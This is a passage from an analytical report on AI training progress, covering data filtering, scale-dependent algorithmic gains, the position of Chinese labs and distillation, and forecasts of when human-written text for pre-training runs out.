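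Anson Ho of Epoch AI largely agrees with Millidge, partly because algorithms seem to have changed too little to explain the measured pace of software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at his best guess of tenfold a year, software would have improved about a million-fold in that time. But he doubts that data explains all of this. Some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text or on other models' outputs still found very fast progress.

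### Filters that favor test-like text

Filtering can raise benchmark scores by selecting text that looks like the benchmarks. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 documents of test questions into 99,965 web pages and scored the whole set with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every sample from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in the top 5%. If test questions have leaked onto the web, a developer who keeps only that top 5% makes them about 20 times more common in the training text. The classifier built for *Gaperon* did not noticeably favor the test questions.

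Filters can also reward style. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained like DCLM's gave many well-written texts a 0% chance of being high-quality, especially texts resembling news articles. Rewriting a rejected page in Wikipedia's style can be enough to get it accepted, according to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026).

The filters may do more than teach models to take tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that classifiers reliably improve benchmark scores, largely by removing bad pages rather than by making a corpus more like the good examples. A model trained on the filtered corpus sometimes even outperforms one trained on the good examples themselves. Still, Patel and Han measured their 12-fold gain mostly with multiple-choice questions, so it could be smaller on tasks such as writing a story or completing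 a long programming project.

### Larger models may need looser filters

Small models can store little, so poor text harms them more. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost any text. Their largest runs used about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, so the result could be very different at that scale.

Mohri and colleagues tested the effect of filtering training data on models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. With a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, the smallest model did best on filtered text. After enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample. These larger models could also benefit from added pages whose words were in random order. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France", so a large enough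 model can learn something from it.

Unfiltered text did better partly because there was more of it. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so the models had to train on them repeatedly. A developer with the whole web has more text, so filtering remains worthwhile at higher levels of compute. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri's team estimate that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb's filtering only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times what Astra used. They extrapolated this from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

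Filtering therefore probably still helps the largest models, but the strictest filters may leave them too little text. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens, but DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion. Developers often train on more than the compute-optimal amount of data, up to 100 times as much according to Patel and Han.

### What better recipes made possible

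Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on recipes mattered little. They measured how much compute newer recipes save in small runs, where the old recipes still work. In large runs, the adjustments to a model's parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and chips can run out of memory. Much research on recipes has gone into preventing such failures. FlashAttention, for example, does one of the main calculations in a transformer faster and with much less memory.

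If a training recipe from 2019 could not complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, no amount of extra compute would let it match a modern recipe at that scale. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not include the benefit of being able to train at larger scales. Statistics on AI progress would count that benefit as growth in compute, because better recipes let developers use more chips.

### Choosing from a fixed supply

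AI agents may soon speed up the search for better data by training small models on different versions of a corpus and comparing their scores, an idea Patel and Han credit to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. But agents that only filter would still be limited to the same pages. Keeping the best tenth of DCLM-Baseline would leave 380 billion tokens, not much more than the 300 billion used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

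Better extraction and looser filters can recover more text from the archive, but they cannot add to what people have written. Patel and Han expect the main source of pre-training progress to stall if synthetic text does not help much, although they have no particular reason to think it won't.

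## Whether better methods can replace compute or depend on it

The shares of credit in the previous sections mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But some methods save a much larger proportion in large runs than in small ones. The benefit of such a method depends on how much compute a developer has, so the resulting gains can't be divided into separate shares for compute and methods.

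The table compares an old method with two hypothetical new ones. It shows the part of the loss that training can remove, scaled so that the old method's value at 10¹⁸ FLOP is 1. The gain is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one.

| Training compute | Old method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.00 | 0.79 (gain of 10) | 0.93 (gain of 2) |
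| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.25 | 0.20 (gain of 10) | 0.15 (gain of 128) |

Method A reaches every result with a tenth of the compute the old method needs, so its scaling curve runs parallel to the old one on a chart with logarithmic axes. Method B's curve is steeper, and its gain over the old method doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a developer starts with the old method at 10¹⁸ FLOP, increases compute a million-fold and also switches to method B. If the switch comes first, it contributes a factor of 2, or 4% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the extra compute comes first, the same switch contributes a factor of 128, or 26%. Switching to method A instead would contribute 14% in either order. A Shapley decomposition would assign method B 15%, even though most of its benefit appears only when the developer makes both changes.

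Most estimates of software progress assume that the benefit of extra compute stays fixed as software improves. Ho and colleagues made this assumption in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. They had too few leading models trained at very different scales to test it.

### Small improvements that do not multiply

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for steeper curves. The researchers tried to identify which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated for the decade to 2023.

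They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference:

| Newer component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87 |
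| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | Represents the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | Transforms the signals within a layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how the size of the adjustments changes | under 1.05 |

The gains were even smaller in combination. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from adopting the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. When Gundlach's team compared the modern model with its predecessor from before the transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern design than it did in its own time, so each ablation exaggerates how much the newer part contributed.

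Adding published estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better data and mixture-of-experts designs, brings the total to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A steeper curve for the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) with up to 20.5 million. LSTMs were a leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly.

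For each design, they fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove.

| Design | A | α | Fall in removable loss from 10 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% |

The transformer's curve is clearly steeper than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The two transformers' curves have nearly the same slope, so the components added since 2017 behave roughly like method A. Changing the optimizer also left the slope almost unchanged.

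### From Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's

Another gain that grows with scale comes from replacing Kaplan's recipe, which put most new compute into model size, with Chinchilla's even split. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the correction is worth by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is right and that developers had followed Kaplan's advice. For a model trained with C FLOP, the gain is

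M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

They used the original Chinchilla constants, so the last column below repeats the calculation with the corrected ones.

| Training compute | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 | 8 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 130 | 39 |

The two recipes are equally good at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, which helps explain why his team missed the difference. With either set of constants, the mistake wastes a lot of compute in large runs.

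### Two changes that make up most of the gain

Gundlach's team then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. (GPT-4 used over a thousand times more.)

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
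| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the gain. Ho's estimate of the total gain is 6.5 times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions could explain the difference. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold. Chips following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold in a decade, so someone training tiny models may have gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

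### Why the rate depends on the baseline

If the gains from better methods grow with scale, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which old method a researcher uses for comparison. A developer could, for example, train a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same methods but about four times more compute each time.

Compared with LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year, because each run is further along the steeper curve than the last. Compared with ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress is zero. Both measurements are correct, and nobody invented anything new over those years.

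Researchers who study released models can mistake this effect for a steady stream of inventions. The measured progress would also stop if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept working just as hard. The claim that "methods improve threefold a year" is therefore incomplete without a scale and a baseline.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest transformer run in the study used only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so reaching 1.3 × 10²² FLOP meant extending the transformer curve by a factor of about 65,000. The LSTM curve must be extended much further. If the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300 at that scale, the matching LSTM would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly as much as GPT-4 used and more than 100 million times the largest LSTM run in the study.

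Small errors in the slopes greatly change estimates extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the two scale-dependent changes always made up most of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that an earlier version of the paper gave a total of 21,400 for 2025. The current curves imply around 7,000 at about the same compute, roughly 10²³ FLOP.

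The LSTM's slope could also be wrong because few people have studied how to scale LSTMs. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and Gundlach's team say better settings could make the LSTM curve steeper. Other research is mixed on whether architecture affects the slope. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 review of open problems, notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture. But Droppo and Elibol had already found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models.

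The paper may also understate how much some gains depend on scale. It treats the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two later estimates, a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

Steeper curves don't explain all of the gains. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. The benefit of an improvement can also shrink with scale. This happened with strict data filtering in experiments by Mohri's team, and Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, has said that many ideas look good in small runs but not in large ones.

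### Which inventions need scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known inventions into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until training runs are large. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. Rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which they classed as compute-independent, gave gains of about 1.7 each.

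They then tested several inventions in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Invention | Group | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

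The results support the division into two groups less well than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The combined gain from the "independent" inventions fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The gains from the "dependent" inventions improved but never reached 1. The published figures are also inconsistent, because both dependent methods ended the larger test with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

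A twofold range of model sizes is too narrow to establish a trend. Measuring training compute alone also leaves out the main benefit of multi-query attention, which is that it saves memory when the model answers users. In one test, this made part of that process 12 times faster.

### Whether large runs are needed to find better methods

A method that works best at scale may look useless in a small experiment. Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's coauthors, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that developers with more compute therefore have an advantage in research as well as in training.

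Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs reach the largest scale. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders have. Experiments of that size may be enough to spot a steeper curve without a full training run.

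In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett looked at the resources used to develop 36 pre-training inventions found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed to develop those that took significant resources doubled every year. Even so, he concluded that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Past progress at a fixed scale could then be a poor guide to what they would achieve.

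### DeepSeek-V3

Developers with fewer chips provide a natural experiment. If better methods can replace compute, these developers should be able to keep up with the leaders or overtake them. If methods depend on compute, these developers should fall further behind as the largest training runs grow.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024. US export controls limited the company's access to advanced chips. Training the model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a restricted version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better, according to Sanderson and colleagues. They credit DeepSeek-V3's efficiency to a mixture-of-experts design, lower-precision arithmetic and a form of attention that needs less memory.

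Llama 3.1 is a weak comparison for DeepSeek-V3 because Meta used a lot of compute for the performance it got. OpenAI's GPT-4o is a harder test. SemiAnalysis scores GPT-4o at 95.5 and DeepSeek-V3 at 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3 to 15 times as much compute as the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3.

But GPT-4o came out seven months earlier. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, seven months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.8. Ordinary progress could explain the lower end of the range, but the upper end would require unusually good methods or help from other companies' models.

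DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer can match a slightly older model with much less compute. But its training run was still about 250 times larger than the 2023 run in Gundlach's calculation, so it does not show that the best methods work without scale. It also cannot be used to test the LSTM result, because American and Chinese developers all train transformers and so both benefit from the steeper curve.

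### The Chinese laboratories in 2026

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, their models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. More recent figures usually cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

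The gap may be wider on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Whether any Chinese model has led depends on the measure. American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026). Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking of agentic coding in mid-2026 (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but above GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). But Epoch AI found that every model to set the record on its own, broader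 index since 2023 was American.

So far, efficient methods have let developers with fewer chips stay close behind the leaders and win particular contests, but not take the overall lead. This pattern fits the view that better methods can partly replace compute. It would also appear if following were easier than leading, because followers know what is possible and can copy published methods.

### Distillation and other help from the frontier

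Followers can also distill the leaders' models, and so benefit from compute that does not appear in their own totals. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but analysts say distillation is not the only explanation for their progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Anthropic blames unauthorized distillation for the narrowing gap and wants tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in that explanation.

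tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and those derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips and purchased training environments as well as distillation. They argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A follower that relied mainly on distillation would soon slow down too, while one with better methods of its own could catch up.

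Tighter US restrictions on chips and distillation may provide some evidence of whether better methods can replace compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts both. But if both restrictions tighten together, a wider gap will not show which one caused it.

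### What larger experiments could settle

Larger training runs could test the steeper curves directly. If Gundlach's fits hold, a transformer should need roughly 200 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP. If the curves become parallel just beyond the range the team measured, the factor would be only about 15. At the price of compute in Grok 4's training run, 10²¹ FLOP costs about $1,000. An LSTM would cost more because it processes tokens in sequence and uses modern chips poorly. Finding good settings would also take many runs, but a company or a well-funded university could easily afford the experiment.

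Researchers also need to repeat Patel and Han's experiment with recipes and corpora at several larger scales to see whether the gain from better text grows, shrinks or stays the same.

Reinforcement learning is harder to test. A model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so the method probably works poorly below a certain scale. Forethought found no conclusive evidence on how its benefit changes at larger scales. To measure this, researchers would have to apply the same procedure to a series of models that differ only in pre-training compute, then test them on tasks unlike those used in training. Shen and colleagues did something similar with small models and chess puzzles.

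## Whether human-written text is running out

Developers who follow the compute-optimal recipe need more text every time they add compute, and people write new text far more slowly than companies install chips. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the best-known forecast of when the text will run out, predicted that language models would use up all high-quality text by 2024. A 2024 revision moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

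### How large the stock is

Villalobos's team began with the pages that search engines can find. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The median estimate for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion after allowing for uncertainty in each input. Common Crawl alone holds an estimated 130 trillion. An upper bound of 3,100 trillion comes from adding up what internet users have posted over the years, including on sites that search engines can't reach.

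They then assumed that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text, because much of it is too poor to be useful. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team treated as multiplying the supply by up to 5. With mid-range values, the result is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

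The 300 trillion figure therefore includes repeats. If repetition multiplies the supply by 3 to 5, there are about 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens of usable text.

The same adjustments explain why the first forecast was wrong. In 2022, the team assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from sources such as books and scientific papers, and estimated a stock of 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that repeating text during training does little harm raised it another two- to fivefold.

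### When training runs would use it all

At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND means that a run with C FLOP needs

D = √(20C/6)

tokens. Data therefore grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the number of tokens grows √5-fold, or about 2.2-fold. A developer who trained on 35 trillion tokens in 2025 would reach 300 trillion in 2.7 years, around the start of 2028. If compute grew only 3.6-fold a year, its average pace from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, it would take 3.4 years.

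Demand for training text grows so fast that even large errors in the estimated stock change the date of the shortage only modestly. Doubling the stock delays the shortage by about ten months, and a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last less than three years longer than one of 100 trillion.

Developers will run out of text sooner if they keep training small models on extra text, which Epoch AI calls overtraining. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute needs √5 times as much text. Training datasets grow by about that much in a year, so the median estimate of when text runs out moves from 2028 to 2027. With 100 times the usual ratio, a run needs ten times as much text, and the estimate moves to 2025. Epoch AI calculated that ratios this high could be the most profitable, although Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B only about tenfold.

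### How the forecast has held up

Villalobos's team put the largest training sets of 2024 at around 10 trillion tokens and found that such sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. These are some of the largest that developers have disclosed, with two smaller ones for comparison:

| Model | Developer | Year | Tokens | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
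| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion | Text |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 2025 | up to 35 trillion | Text |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | 40 trillion | Text, images and video |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 2026 | 17 trillion | Text, nearly half of it synthetic |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | Text |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 2026 | 30 trillion | Human-written text and code |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 2026 | about 100 trillion | Text and images |

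The figures for Llama 3 and Qwen are from Import AI (2025), a newsletter, and the one for Llama 4 Scout is from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. KOCPC, a technology site, reports the figure for MiniMax M3, the only one above the forecast. That model was trained on interleaved text and images, so its total is a poor measure of how much text it used.

Among models trained on text, the largest disclosed totals stopped growing after 2025. These totals don't measure human writing directly. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, which leaves at most 9 trillion from people. Some totals count the same text more than once. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how many times the model was trained on each source and includes every repeat in its total. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, because some tokenizers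 fit more text into each token. The 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026), a Korean and English model, would be more than 15 trillion with other recent tokenizers.

Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, leaving out synthetic text and trying to remove pages written by AI. This total is the best evidence of how much human text a company can gather. It is 30% to 50% of the 60 to 100 trillion different tokens the forecast implies.

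The leading American companies rarely disclose how much text they train on, but their compute gives a rough idea of how much they would need. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 56 trillion tokens under the compute-optimal recipe, very close to the forecast for 2026. DeepSeek used many more tokens per parameter, training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with a reported 49 billion active parameters, or about 670 tokens for each. At that ratio, a run with Astra's compute would need about 325 trillion tokens, slightly more than the estimated stock.

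These figures are rough, because Astra's compute also includes reinforcement learning and the 20-to-1 rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Still, they suggest that developers cannot overtrain their largest models as heavily as DeepSeek overtrained V4-Pro without a lot of repeated or synthetic text.

### Repeating text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value. In one test, a model trained for four epochs (full passes through the data) on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

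They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with the number of new tokens that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For 1 trillion different tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
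| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |
| No limit | no limit | 16 trillion |

Villalobos's team limited the benefit to a factor of 5, which takes about six passes.

The last rows of the table are too optimistic. The formula assumes that more passes over the data never hurt, but some of Muennighoff's models got worse partway through training, including models that made 44 passes. The team left most such runs out of the fit. They also never tested more than 178 billion different tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth reportedly used more than 30 trillion, about 170 times as many, according to a comment in the online discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, so the results may not hold at that scale.

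Repeating data also changes the best model size. With 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model with 27% fewer parameters, trained for more passes over the data, beat one sized by the Chinchilla recipe. Adding Python code helped as much as having up to twice as many tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

### Using more compute on the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get if text were limited but compute were not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, adding more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorized the training text instead of learning patterns that also hold in new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

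Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorization. The best setting for large models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of parameters. The formula predicts that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

The second remedy was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Each model starts from different random values and probably picks up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the predicted limit for any single model.

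| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard methods | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. Nobody can train an infinite number of infinitely large models, but an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched a standard model trained on 3.75 times as much text. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, so Kim's team also trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

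In another test, Kim's team continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on math text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three math benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model that used 73 billion. The team calls this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of the gain comes from the comparison model's weak settings. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text was enough to raise a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5% with the same 4 billion tokens.

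If these methods worked at full scale, a fivefold gain would delay the shortage by about two years. Kim's baseline already includes repetition, so the gain would come on top of the 300 trillion tokens. But the largest test used 1.6 billion tokens, about 20,000 times less than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The gain held steady up to that point, and the fitted curves predict that it will continue.

### Sources beyond the public web

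Private text is the largest untapped source. Villalobos's team estimates that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate the writers' privacy, and the text is split among competing companies. Meta already trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI assistant.

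Scanned books are a much smaller source. If developers scanned 100 million books averaging 80,000 words each, they would get about 10 trillion tokens. That would add 10% to 17% to the supply of usable text and delay the shortage by about two months. Books might be more useful per token than web pages, because they are usually better edited and cover subjects in more depth.

Companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but Villalobos's team puts the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. Paid writing makes more sense for small amounts of expert material.

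Developers already train models on images and video. Villalobos's team estimated that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, and concluded that this would not be enough to prevent a shortage. A model may also learn less about language or reasoning from a token of video than from a token of text. Scientific data, such as genome sequences, is far more plentiful, but researchers don't know how much it would help a language model.

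### What reduces the usable supply

Website owners can tell Common Crawl's program not to copy their pages. This keeps new pages out of later archives, although developers may still have older copies. Common Crawl also misses much of the content behind paywalls and logins. Pages also disappear, and estimates of how many links stop working each year range from 2% to 16%.

Copyright rulings could have a larger effect, because they could cover text that developers already hold. US courts have not settled whether developers may generally train on copyrighted work without permission. If blocking and court rulings together removed half of the usable text, the shortage would come about ten months earlier. The harm could be greater if the lost half included most professionally edited news and books. Some developers buy licenses, and DeepSeek lists licensed data and public web pages as its two main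 sources for pre-training.

AI-written text makes human text harder to find. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl had collected since 2021. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

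The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, says only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random sample. The program also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those were probably false alarms. But *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a different archive and also found that 35% of newly published websites had AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

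AI writing is much more common on commercial sites. In early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

New AI-written pages leave old human ones in place, so they have little effect on the total stock of human text. Villalobos's team expects that stock to grow by 0% to 10% a year. If a third of new text comes from AI, the upper figure falls to less than 7%, but this makes little difference when demand more than doubles each year. AI pages are a larger problem for text about recent events and discoveries, which older archives cannot supply. Developers have to filter new crawls more carefully, partly because AI text may harm the models trained on it. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated pages from its web data for V4, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

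### Whether the limit will matter soon

Some researchers think the shortage has already begun. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, argue that text now limits pre-training more than compute does. They expect the next generation of models to need about 100 times more compute and ten times more data, which would leave developers with about a tenth of the text they need. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument, noting that web text grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially.

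Others expect developers to find ways around the limit. Villalobos's team does not think human text can sustain the current growth of training sets beyond this decade, but they think synthetic data, other media and more efficient training will probably fill the gap. Epoch AI expects companies to invest much more in these alternatives as text becomes scarce. In 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

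Even if developers used all the available text, they could still improve their models by making them larger. Epoch AI calculates that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute under the usual approach of increasing model size and data together. The corrected Chinchilla constants give a limit of about 80 times. Reaching either limit would take an infinitely large model, so each further gain would take more compute than the last.

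The two sides disagree partly because they have different standards for usable text. DCLM-Baseline's strict filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, so a developer who accepts nothing else would have to train on them about nine times to match DeepSeek's 33 trillion. By that standard, good text ran short some time ago. With a looser filter and four to six passes over the data, a developer probably has enough text for a compute-optimal run several times larger than Astra's.

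Disclosed training sets have recently stopped growing, which fits both views. Developers may have run out of text worth adding, or they may have found that better text and more reinforcement learning improved their models more than additional web pages would.

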